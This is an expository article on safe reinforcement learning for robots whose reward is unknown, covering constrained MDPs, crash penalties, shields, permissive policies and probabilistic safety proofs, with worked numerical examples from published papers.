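# Learning a Robot's Unknown Reward Function Under Safety Constraints

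## Acting safely before the reward is known

In reinforcement learning, a machine improves its behaviour by trial. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Engineers usually write the reward function in advance. For some robots they cannot, because nobody knows how good an action is until the robot has carried it out or a person has judged the result. The robot then has to explore, but some of the actions it could try would break it or hurt somebody. Research on safe learning with an unknown reward studies how a robot can collect the missing information while following its safety rules from the first move.

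*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach the opposite corner of a grid while a janitor moves around the same grid at random. At each step the robot either turns on the spot or drives one tile forward, using an amount of fuel that depends on the surface beneath it. The robot has a full model of its own movements and the janitor's random walk, so it can calculate the probability of a collision before it sets off. But it doesn't know how much fuel a surface requires until it drives there. It has to find the route that uses the least fuel without running into the janitor during the search.

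### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for where each action leads. The next state depends only on the current state and action. In the janitor problem, a state can record the robot's tile and heading and the janitor's tile. The probabilities come from the janitor's random steps, and the reward is the negative of the fuel burnt. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. Junges and colleagues call this a "scheduler", and other papers call it a "strategy" or "controller".

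A policy earns a stream of rewards, and the return adds them up:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. In an example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, which means the shorter route is better. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the task ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, the robot in effect plans about two seconds ahead.

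Q-learning is the standard way to find a good policy when nobody supplies the rewards. The algorithm keeps a number Q(s,a) for every state and action, its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the method among many others. After each move the algorithm corrects one entry:

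Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the robot's estimate for driving east is −10. Driving east burns 3 units of fuel, for a reward of −3, and the robot's best estimate from the new tile is −9. With γ = 1, the new estimate is −3 + (−9) = −12, and with α = 0.5 the entry moves halfway there, to −11.

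Junges and colleagues deliberately start the entries too high. Driving on an untested surface then appears to need little fuel until the robot tries it, so the robot explores most of the grid. This is a sensible way to learn about fuel use, but the update contains no term for safety. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state, including those that drive the robot into the janitor.

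### Why the reward may be missing

In the grid, the fuel use is unknown only because nobody has yet driven over the ground and measured it with a sensor. In other cases, the unknown part of the reward is a human judgement. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives as examples the personal preferences of the people who work with a machine, and considerations that its designers overlooked and an operator raises later. The safety rules can still be perfectly clear. For example, a self-driving car must never jump a red light, whatever its passengers think about cornering speed.

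*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard it is to write down a reward for driving. Among the things the reward has to measure are progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Somebody then has to weigh these against one another, and the right weights may differ between regions and between owners. A reward that counts progress but leaves out passenger experience can produce a car that lurches. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had arrived at their published reward functions. All eight groups that answered had guessed a formula, trained a car on it, and adjusted the weights until the driving looked acceptable. So even a published reward function may be a provisional estimate that its designers would still revise.

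### Three different unknowns

Papers on safe exploration use "unknown" for at least three things: the reward (what an action is worth), the dynamics (where an action leads) and the safety limit (which states are dangerous). In the janitor problem only the reward is unknown, so one can calculate whether the robot would collide with anything before it moves.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, study a robot that has a definition of harm but doesn't fully know its own dynamics, so it cannot predict exactly where its motion will take it. It needs a cautious policy to fall back on from the outset, and the proof guarantees safety with high probability rather than certainty. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), the robot starts without the task function or the safety function. It knows only that places where the safety function exceeds a given threshold are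 off limits, and it has to find out which places those are. It begins inside a region where some safe action is always available. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the robot also measures both functions as it moves, and it spends a separate first phase mapping safety before it pursues any reward.

A guarantee for one of these cases does not apply to the others. For example, a perfect model of the janitor does little to keep a robot safe if its model of its own brakes is wrong.

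When a function is unknown, the robot has to predict its values at places it has not visited and estimate how wrong those predictions may be. A Gaussian process does both. It is a statistical model in which the function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at any two points. Suppose a robot expects slopes of about 5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2, and measures 2 degrees where it stands. With a common kernel and a length scale of one metre, the correlation with a point one metre away is 0.61, so the prediction there drops to 3.2 degrees and the standard deviation to 1.6. Three metres away the correlation is only 0.01, so the robot still expects 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Confidence bounds of two standard deviations run from 0 to 6.4 degrees at the near point and from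 1 to 9 degrees at the far one. If the robot tips over at 7 degrees, it may try the near point but not yet the far one.

The robot judges safety by the worst value in the confidence band, but often judges reward by the best, since a place that might be excellent is worth visiting. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* does this by planning with the estimated reward plus a margin inside the region already certified as safe. These methods depend on the kernel. If the ground has a ditch narrower than the length scale allows for, the bounds are too tight and the certificate is wrong. The proofs rule this out by assumption. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, assume a known constant that limits how irregular the dynamics can be.

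### What "safe" can mean

The strictest requirement is that the robot never enters a bad state. Wen and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They call a rule a safety rule if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the robot does later can repair it. The robot must also avoid states that have not failed yet but from which every path leads to failure, such as a car already going too fast for the bend. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) draws attention to these states. If a janitor is moving at random, the rule must also hold for every step the janitor could take, however unlikely.

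Junges and colleagues use a softer rule that caps the probability of ever reaching a bad state at λ. In their janitor test, λ is 0.1, so a policy that collides in one crossing out of ten would pass.

The third requirement puts a number on harm. Each action carries a safety cost c, separate from the reward, and the expected total must stay below a limit d:

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a limit, d, on the average cost per run. A limit of d = 1 therefore allows one run in a hundred to have a cost of 100 if the other ninety-nine are harmless.

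*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows how these rules are related. If every step in a bad state has a safety cost of 1 and there is no discount, the expected total cost is the expected number of bad steps. The probability of ever entering a bad state can't be larger than that number, so limiting the number to 0.02 also limits the probability to 2%. But limiting the probability to 2% doesn't limit the expected number of bad steps to 0.02. A robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in a bad state for 50 steps meets the probability limit, yet its expected number of bad steps is 0.5.

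Discounting weakens the link between the limit d and the probability of a collision. With γ = 0.95, a collision at step 100 adds only 0.006 to the discounted total, so a robot that is certain to collide at that step still satisfies d = 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this gap. Its constraint covers T+1 steps, adding 1 − δ/(T+1) to a total for each unsafe step and subtracting δ/(T+1) for each safe one, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. Without discounting, this caps the expected number of unsafe steps at δ, which also caps the probability of any unsafe step at δ. With discounting, that probability can exceed δ by an amount that grows with δT(1−γ). Even the undiscounted constraint rules out some policies that meet the probability limit.

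### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Any of these requirements can apply only to the robot's final policy or to every policy it tries during training. Wachi and colleagues record which of these two kinds of safety proof each published method has. Among the methods they list that learn by acting under a limit on expected total safety cost, one has a proof of safety during training, compared with seven of the eight they list for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step. They judge that the stricter formulations usually lead to less reward.

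A program that learns in a simulator may only need to be safe once it has finished learning. On hardware, each unsafe trial happens in the physical world and can do damage. A trial is unsafe if it breaks the safety requirement, whether or not damage follows. A crash, meaning a failed trial that somebody has to stop or reset, often yields no usable reward measurement, so the robot may learn little about its task from it.

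Wendl and colleagues treat reward and safety differently for this reason. Poor performance during learning is tolerable, and they add it up as regret:

R(N) = Σ [ J(best safe policy) − J(policy in episode n) ], summed over episodes 1 to N

Regret is the total gap, over all episodes, between the expected return J of the best safe policy and that of the policy the robot used. If the best safe route earns 10 and the robot's first four attempts earn 6, 8, 9 and 10, the regret is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. Because the comparison is with the best safe policy, the robot incurs no regret for avoiding an unsafe shortcut. The safety limit must hold in each episode separately, so a good tenth episode cannot make up for a violation in the third.

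### Why a crash penalty does not settle the matter

An alternative to a separate safety cost is to subtract a large penalty from the reward for each crash and then use ordinary learning. For example, a robot might choose between a safe route with a reward of 6 and a risky route with an average reward of 10 before any penalty and a 5% chance of a crash. With a penalty C, the risky route's expected reward is 10 − 0.05C, which falls below 6 only when C exceeds 80. A penalty of 100 therefore keeps the robot on the safe route.

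Now suppose nobody had measured the risky route's reward, and it turns out to be 100. Under the same penalty, the route is worth 95, so the robot takes it every time. C would have to exceed 1,880 to prevent that. The route is as dangerous as before, but the C needed to keep the robot off it depends on the reward, which the robot was sent out to discover.

One way to keep a robot safe is to give failure a very large penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that when each action has a single certain outcome and no failure is acceptable, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy safe under mild conditions, and a larger one does no harm to it. But the threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how long the robot takes to fail once failure is unavoidable, and often nobody can compute it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that takes 50 steps to arrive multiplies the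 required penalty by roughly 190. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty from the smallest and largest possible rewards, which helps if an engineer has trustworthy bounds on them. Such bounds may well exist for fuel use, but not for an operator's taste until somebody imposes a scale.

The reply fails once the rules allow a little risk. If a crash rate of 2% is acceptable, the robot could take the risky route on two trips out of five and average 7.6 instead of 6. No penalty makes the robot prefer this mixture. With a penalty below 80 it always takes the risky route, above 80 it never does, and at exactly 80 every mixture scores the same, even the one with the most crashes. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in a two-state example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks with a permitted level of risk.

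Very large penalties also make the robot give up reward. For example, a third route might give a reward of 7 with one crash per thousand trips. At C = 1,880 its expected value is 7 − 1.88 = 5.12, so the robot chooses the route with a reward of 6 instead, although the third route's 0.1% crash risk is far below the 2% limit. *CSPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training neural networks, where large penalty coefficients make the learning signal noisier and can lead to overly cautious behaviour.

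Published collision penalties tend to be too small. Knox and colleagues were able to evaluate nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. They also calculated how many kilometres per collision a car must average under each function before driving scores higher than staying parked. For all nine, that distance was no greater than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, though the comparison is unfair to one function, which was written for a racing game. One argument for a small penalty is that a large one can teach a car that still drives badly that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start small during training and grow to its true value. That may fix the final policy, but it means collisions are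 penalized least early in training, when the car drives worst.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. A fixed coefficient sets how much one goal counts against another but not the level of compliance, so engineers search for a workable value by trial and error. In one of their examples, which concerns the size of a neural network, the search took seven full training runs. They suggest stating the limit and letting an algorithm adjust the coefficient, raising it while the system violates the limit and lowering it when there is slack. This removes the guesswork and can work well for a final policy, although Massiani and colleagues cite a simulation benchmark in which plain penalties beat a purpose-built constrained method. On a physical robot, however, the adjustable coefficient creates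 a safety problem because it typically starts at zero and rises in response to violations, so the robot finds the right penalty through unsafe trials.

Wen et al. and Junges et al. both compute a permissive policy before the robot moves. This policy allows several actions in each state and excludes those that would break the safety requirement. The robot then learns its reward using only the allowed actions, so neither method needs an exchange rate between safety and reward.

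## Proofs for absolute safety rules

An absolute safety rule allows no violations. To prove that a robot obeys such a rule while it learns, Wen and colleagues treat the task as a game between two players, the robot and its surroundings. In their main test case, two robots take turns moving on a square grid. The learning robot may move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. The other robot, which nobody controls, must move to a neighbouring cell. The learning robot must never share a cell with the other robot.

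The learner knows every state of the game, every move open to either player, and the single state each move leads to. It doesn't know how the other robot picks its moves, so the proof has to hold for every possible way of picking them. The learner also doesn't know its own reward function and observes rewards only as it acts. In the test, the reward is 1 whenever the learner's move leaves the two robots diagonal to each other, and 0 otherwise.

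The safety rule is a formula in temporal logic, which combines yes-or-no facts about a state (such as "the learner is in cell 4") using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. "Always p" requires p at every step, "next p" requires it at the following step, and "eventually p" requires it at some step, with no deadline. A policy is winning if every sequence of moves that can occur under it satisfies the formula. On the grid, the formula requires the two robots to always be in different cells.

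### Deleting the unsafe moves

The first stage computes a permissive policy without using the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard calculation, which works backwards from failure. It starts with the set of states that break the rule, then adds each state where the environment can move into the set and each state where all the robot's moves lead into it. It repeats this step until the set stops growing, which takes time proportional to the size of the game. The remaining states form the winning region, where the robot can stay safe forever. The permissive policy allows every action that keeps the robot in this region.

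On the grid, a collision is one move away whenever the learner ends its turn next to the other robot. The permissive policy therefore forbids only ending a turn next to the other robot.

The second stage deletes every action that the permissive policy forbids. What remains is a smaller game in which no sequence of moves breaks the rule, so a learning algorithm can explore all of it. Wen and colleagues use maximin-Q learning, a variant of an earlier algorithm for two-player games. It resembles ordinary Q-learning but assumes the worst reply from the surroundings. For a game with strict turns, one can write the update as

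Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · min_b max_a′ Q(s_b,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here b runs over the replies open to the other player, s_b is the state after reply b, and a′ runs over the actions the robot may take there. Suppose a move earns 1 and the other player has two replies, after which the learner's best entries are 8 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An optimistic learner would use the 8 instead and get 8.2.

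The resulting policy has the highest return the robot can guarantee against any opponent. If the other robot wanders at random, like the janitor in the earlier example, a bolder policy that is just as safe may have a higher average return.

### Why safety and reward separate

A permissive policy is winning and contains every winning policy that works without memory of earlier states. It is maximally permissive if it contains every winning policy of any kind. In that case, the policies left after the deletion are exactly the ones that obey the rule, so the best policy in the smaller game is also the best safe policy in the original one. A wrong estimate of the reward can make the robot perform badly, but it can't cause a collision.

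A maximally permissive policy always exists for a safety rule, because a violation happens at a definite step. Before that step, the robot must have left the winning region, and the permissive policy forbids the action that took it out. Forbidding this action excludes no policy that guarantees safety, since outside the region some sequence of replies defeats the robot whatever it does. For safety formulas in general, the worst-case time to compute the policy grows doubly exponentially. If the rule only relates each step to the next, as on the grid, the time need only grow in proportion to the number of moves in the game and the length of the formula.

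Wen and colleagues show that the argument fails for "eventually" rules, using a game with two states and no opponent. In state s₀, the robot can stay or move to s₁, and either action earns 10. In s₁, it earns nothing. The rule is that the robot must eventually visit s₁.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot remains in s₁ once it gets there. It earns 10 in total if it moves at once, 19 if it stays in s₀ for one turn first, 69 if it stays for ten and 99.5 if it stays for fifty. The total approaches 100 as the delay grows, but only a robot that stays in s₀ forever earns the full 100, and that robot never does what it is required to do. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal winning policy would need infinite memory. In fact, with discounting, no winning policy is optimal, because another that waits one turn longer always earns more.

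The same game has no maximally permissive policy. Such a policy would have to allow the robot to stay for any finite number of turns, so it could never forbid staying. But then it would also allow the robot to stay forever.

### The grid experiments

Wen and colleagues ran the collision game on a laptop for six grid sizes.

| Grid | States after deletion | Time to compute permissive policy (s) | Learning time (s) | Learning iterations |
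|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 120 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 432 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 |

The learner needed between 740 and 810 iterations per state at every size, so total iterations grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. The time to compute the permissive policy grew much faster, by a factor of 3,000 for 162 times as many states, despite the theoretical bound. Thirteen minutes of learning on a laptop is practical. But the proof makes moves safe without reducing their number, so if each iteration were a physical move lasting one second, a robot would need six months to learn on the largest grid.

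If the learner needs at least k moves before the one that earns its first reward, no policy can guarantee more than γᵏ/(1 − γ). On the 4 × 4 grid, the learner can always reach a diagonal position within three moves, so with γ = 0.9 the limits are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for k from 0 to 3. The learned values converged to exactly these limits, so the learned policy is optimal.

In a second test, the learner also had to keep revisiting two corners of the grid as long as the other robot kept revisiting the other two. The learner can delay these visits for any length of time, so the return it can achieve should hardly change. The learned values were still lower, because the permissive policy excluded some winning policies that delay the visits.

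A third test measured the effect of this loss. On a 3 × 3 grid, the learner had to keep returning to either of two corners. Wen and colleagues first used a permissive policy without memory. They then replaced the open-ended requirement with a deadline, using a counter that records the moves since the last visit and must stay below a limit. A robot misses a deadline at a definite step, so the new rule is a safety rule, and a maximally permissive policy exists for each limit.

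| Counter limit | Highest learned return | Learning iterations | Learning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (basic permissive policy) | 5.74 | 200,000 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 330,000 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 550,000 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 | 41.5 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 1,720,000 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 | 275.9 |

Even the tightest deadline gave a much higher return than the basic permissive policy, with about the same amount of learning. The basic policy has no record of the last visit, so it can't allow a detour now and forbid the same detour later. Looser deadlines bring the return close to its ceiling of 10, but further gains take increasingly more iterations. Raising the deadline from 14 to 20 adds 0.16 to the return and triples the number of iterations. It is therefore better to put a deadline on a duty when possible.

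### Shields

Wen and colleagues compute the permissive policy for the whole game and store one number for every state and action. This is infeasible for a robot that steers by camera images. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put the safety calculation into a separate component, the shield. They compute the shield from the safety rule and a rough model that includes only what matters for safety. The learner can then be any algorithm, including a neural network.

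One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, depending on demand. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, and the learner has to find out how to keep energy use low.

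If the valve opens at 94 litres and nobody draws any water, three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening when the level is above 93. After the valve closes, the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may open again, so when the water runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The rule and the rough model together form a game of 602 states, from which Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second, without considering the heater's energy use.

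A shield can work in two ways. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has picked and replaces it if it is unsafe. After a replacement, the learner can record a punishment for the unsafe action, which discourages that action but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Or it can assign that action the reward that the replacement earned, but then it may keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. In one of the grid experiments, only a learner that offered the shield three ranked choices and received no punishment found the best path.

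Neither form stops a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the environment together make up another MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. For this to hold, the shield must not change over time, and the learner may need to observe the shield's internal state.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the tank, learners with and without shields found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Shielding made no difference to the learner's performance in Seaquest. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 work on software for building shields, also has an unshielded agent that reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking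 the safety rule throughout training, which supports the view that a good reward is no evidence of safety.

Shields often speed up learning, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that they can also slow it, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalise. The people who ran these simulations also supplied the models behind the shields, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the calculation is correct. It is little evidence that a shield would keep a robot safe when its model is only approximately right.

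### Continuous states, and wrappers

A grid has finitely many states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the continuous space into small cells and solves the safety game on them. If the game includes every possible transition between cells, the resulting shield is provably safe for the continuous system. For complicated dynamics, however, no algorithm can always determine which transitions are possible. The tool therefore simulates the system from a few points in each cell, and may miss a rare transition.

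Their example is a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion with as few hits as possible. A learner trained only to minimize hits never hit the ball, and all 10,000 of its test runs failed. Computing the shield over 1.43 million cells took 218 seconds. With the shield, the learner used about 35 hits in two minutes and had no failures in 10,000 runs. The chance of failure per run is therefore at most 0.053% (about one in 1,900), with 99% confidence. This is a good result, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

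Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address another weakness of shields, which are useless in a state where their rules forbid every action. They encode the rules and the robot's movements in a temporal logic that handles real numbers, and check before deployment that every state has at least one allowed action. One of their rules stops the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain time, so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop. For one setting of this rule, 500 test episodes never produced a state without an allowed action, but the check showed that such states exist.

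Kim and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances along a fixed set of rays. Two well-trained policies collided in 3% of runs without the shield and in none with it. A policy that received no lidar data collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules alone reduced this to zero and raised its success rate from 22% to 40%. Adding the loop rule and choosing corrections close to the policy's own action raised the success rate to 69%, but the policy then collided in about 1% of runs. The proof assumes that the sensor detects every obstacle in the way, and Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lidar missed. They say that more rays would prevent them.

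*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a trained policy with a fallback policy that provably reaches a goal region and stays there. At each step, the wrapper chooses which policy to run using a learned estimate of future reward and a random draw. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination also provably reaches the goal eventually, and the wrapper needs no model of the robot when it runs. But the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits along the way, and it is used only after training, so it can't replace a shield for a robot that is still learning its reward.

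### What if the model is wrong?

The main objection to all these proofs is that they are about a model. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield no longer has to prevent anything. In the water tank, a valve that lets in 2.5 litres a second would add 7.5 litres in three seconds. The shield would still allow it to open at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow.

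One reply is to use a cautious model. An absolute rule depends only on which events are possible, not on how probable they are. An engineer who doubts that the inflow is at most 2 litres can assume 3, and the shield will then block opening above 90. This slightly reduces the tank's working range, but the proof then covers any inflow up to 3 litres. A cautious model works well when physics or a data sheet provides a bound on the unknown quantity. It doesn't help when an event was left out of the model because nobody thought of it, or when a camera system misclassifies a person as a shadow.

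Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, make the shield less conservative by tightening the bounds on unknown parameters while the system runs. In their example, a train with unknown braking strength must stop before a certain point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. The shield assumes the weakest braking consistent with the current bounds on both. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and the controller commands a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If θ is known only to be at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 and the shield must allow 500 metres for stopping. Once measurements have shown that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 and the required distance falls to about 235 metres.

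The safety proof covers all values within the bounds, so nobody has to repeat it when the bounds change, and tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. But the bounds come from noisy measurements and hold only with a chosen probability, so the guarantee is no longer absolute. The guarantee also depends on the equation having the right form. For example, a model with a constant θ would not fit brakes that fade as they heat up.

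Another reply is to check the model's assumptions at run time. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, test this on a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true in training, and a learner with a fixed shield obeyed the rules in every run, but it failed in every run once the two occurred together in deployment. Two methods that limit safety cost instead of using a shield also did well in training and then failed in about 99% of deployment runs.

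Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that pauses normal operation when it observes something the model excludes. A program then weakens the false assumption, relaxes the rules if no policy can still satisfy them, and computes a new shield. With the monitor, the learner succeeded in every run in training and deployment, and its average reward in deployment was slightly lower than with the fixed shield (−765 against −747).

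That success rate measures only obedience to the repaired rules. The repaired rule requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane. This is sensible in a mine, but the program dropped part of the original requirement to get there. The repair also adds an assumption that the methane keeps clearing for long enough to pump the water out. And the monitor reacts only after the model has proved wrong. In the mine there was still time to respond, but if a robot arm reaches further than its model allows, the first sign of the error may be a collision.

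Data can also replace part of the hand-written model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each unknown transition probability from earlier runs or a simulator, and computes a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. In its experiments, shields built on single best estimates could break the safety requirement. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also builds its shield from data, using one dataset to enlarge the safe region and another to certify it. Both methods give guarantees that hold with high probability.

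If no earlier data exist, the robot has to collect them itself, but a strict shield blocks the actions for which it has the least data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield while the robot learns, and finds a trade-off between safety and exploring actions that the shield does not currently allow.

The more events a model includes, the fewer actions remain safe against all of them, and eventually there may be none. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that shares the air with other aircraft. If those aircraft can fly in any way at all, the drone can't rule out a collision, so no absolute shield exists. The practical solution is then to weaken the requirement to allow a small probability of collision.

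## Proofs when a small chance of failure is allowed

Junges and colleagues show how a robot can learn when its chance of reaching a bad state during a run must be at most λ. As in the janitor grid, the robot knows the transition probabilities but has to discover the movement costs, although it has a lower and an upper bound for each. It has to find the policy that reaches its goal at the lowest expected cost, and every policy it tries while learning must also keep the chance of reaching a bad state at or below λ.

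Under an absolute rule, one can judge each action separately by whether it keeps the robot in the winning region. With λ above zero, whether an action is acceptable can depend on how much risk the robot takes elsewhere.

### Safe choices that conflict

Junges and colleagues give a small example with λ = 0.3. The robot picks action a or b in state s₀ and action c or d in state s₁, and state s₂ is bad. If it picks a and c, it reaches s₂ with probability 0.36. The other three combinations are safe. These results would follow, for instance, if a led to s₁ with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, if c then led to s₂ with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4, and if the robot otherwise ended up somewhere harmless:

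| | then c | then d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **b** | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Each of the four actions belongs to at least one of the three safe policies. But a permissive policy that pools these policies allows both actions in both states, so the robot may pick a and then c, which is unsafe. To be safe, the permissive policy must exclude either a or c. Neither of the two resulting permissive policies contains the other, and which one is better depends on movement costs that the robot has not yet measured.

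In this example, the robot could also remember whether it took action a and, if so, avoid c. More generally, one could list every set of actions that together break the limit, and forbid only those sets. Junges and colleagues prove that this list can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Their proof uses n states in a row with a bad state at the end. In each state, a cautious action moves the robot forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes it permanently out of danger. A bold action always moves it forward. The limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.5^(n/2 + 1). A robot that is bold in half the states reaches the bad state with probability 0.5^(n/2), which is twice the limit. If it is bold in one state fewer, it meets the limit exactly. Every set of n/2 bold actions is therefore a separate conflict that disappears if any one of them is dropped. There are 6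 such sets for n = 4, 184,756 for n = 20 and about 138 billion for n = 40.

This makes a complete list impractical, but a shorter description may still exist. In this chain, the rule "be bold in fewer than n/2 states" covers every case. A general method may not find such a rule, so Junges and colleagues settle for permissive policies that each contain only some of the safe policies, and try several in turn.

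### The learning loop

Each round begins with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For each state and action, a yes-or-no variable records whether the permissive policy allows the action. For each state s, a number p(s) between 0 and 1 is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state from there. The solver has to satisfy four constraints:

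1. p(initial state) ≤ λ.
2. Every state has at least one allowed action.
3. p(s) = 1 in every bad state.
4. If the policy allows action a in state s, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Under the probabilities assumed above, if the solver allows a, b and d, constraint 4 requires p(s₁) ≥ 0.4 and p(s₀) ≥ 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is below the limit of 0.3. If it also allows c, p(s₁) must be at least 0.6 and p(s₀) at least 0.36, which contradicts constraint 1. Because constraint 4 applies to every allowed action, the limit holds however the robot picks among them, even if Q-learning changes the robot's choices halfway through a run.

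The constraints don't require the solver to allow as many actions as possible, so the prototype adds actions one at a time until no more can be added.

The robot then runs Q-learning using only the allowed actions. It records the true cost of each action it takes and ends the round with the lowest-cost policy it can find under the current restrictions. The expected cost of the best policy found so far is an upper bound on the optimum, because that policy is safe.

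To get a lower bound, the method calculates the lowest-cost policy for the whole MDP while ignoring the safety limit. It uses measured costs where they exist and assumes the lowest possible cost for every untried action, so no safe policy can have a lower cost. If the two bounds meet, the robot has the best safe policy and can stop. It can also stop when its expected cost falls below a preset target. Otherwise, the method excludes the policy just learned by adding a constraint that requires the solver to forbid at least one of that policy's choices, and the next round begins.

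The bounds may never meet. Suppose the lowest-cost safe route has a cost of 20, and a forbidden shortcut has a true cost of 30 but a known minimum of 2. The robot never takes the shortcut, so it never measures its cost, and the lower bound stays at 2. Measuring the shortcut wouldn't help if its true cost were 2, because the calculation would still count an unsafe route as available.

The loop ends at the latest when the solver finds no new permissive policy. From this, Junges and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete, but in the worst case it must go through every safe policy.

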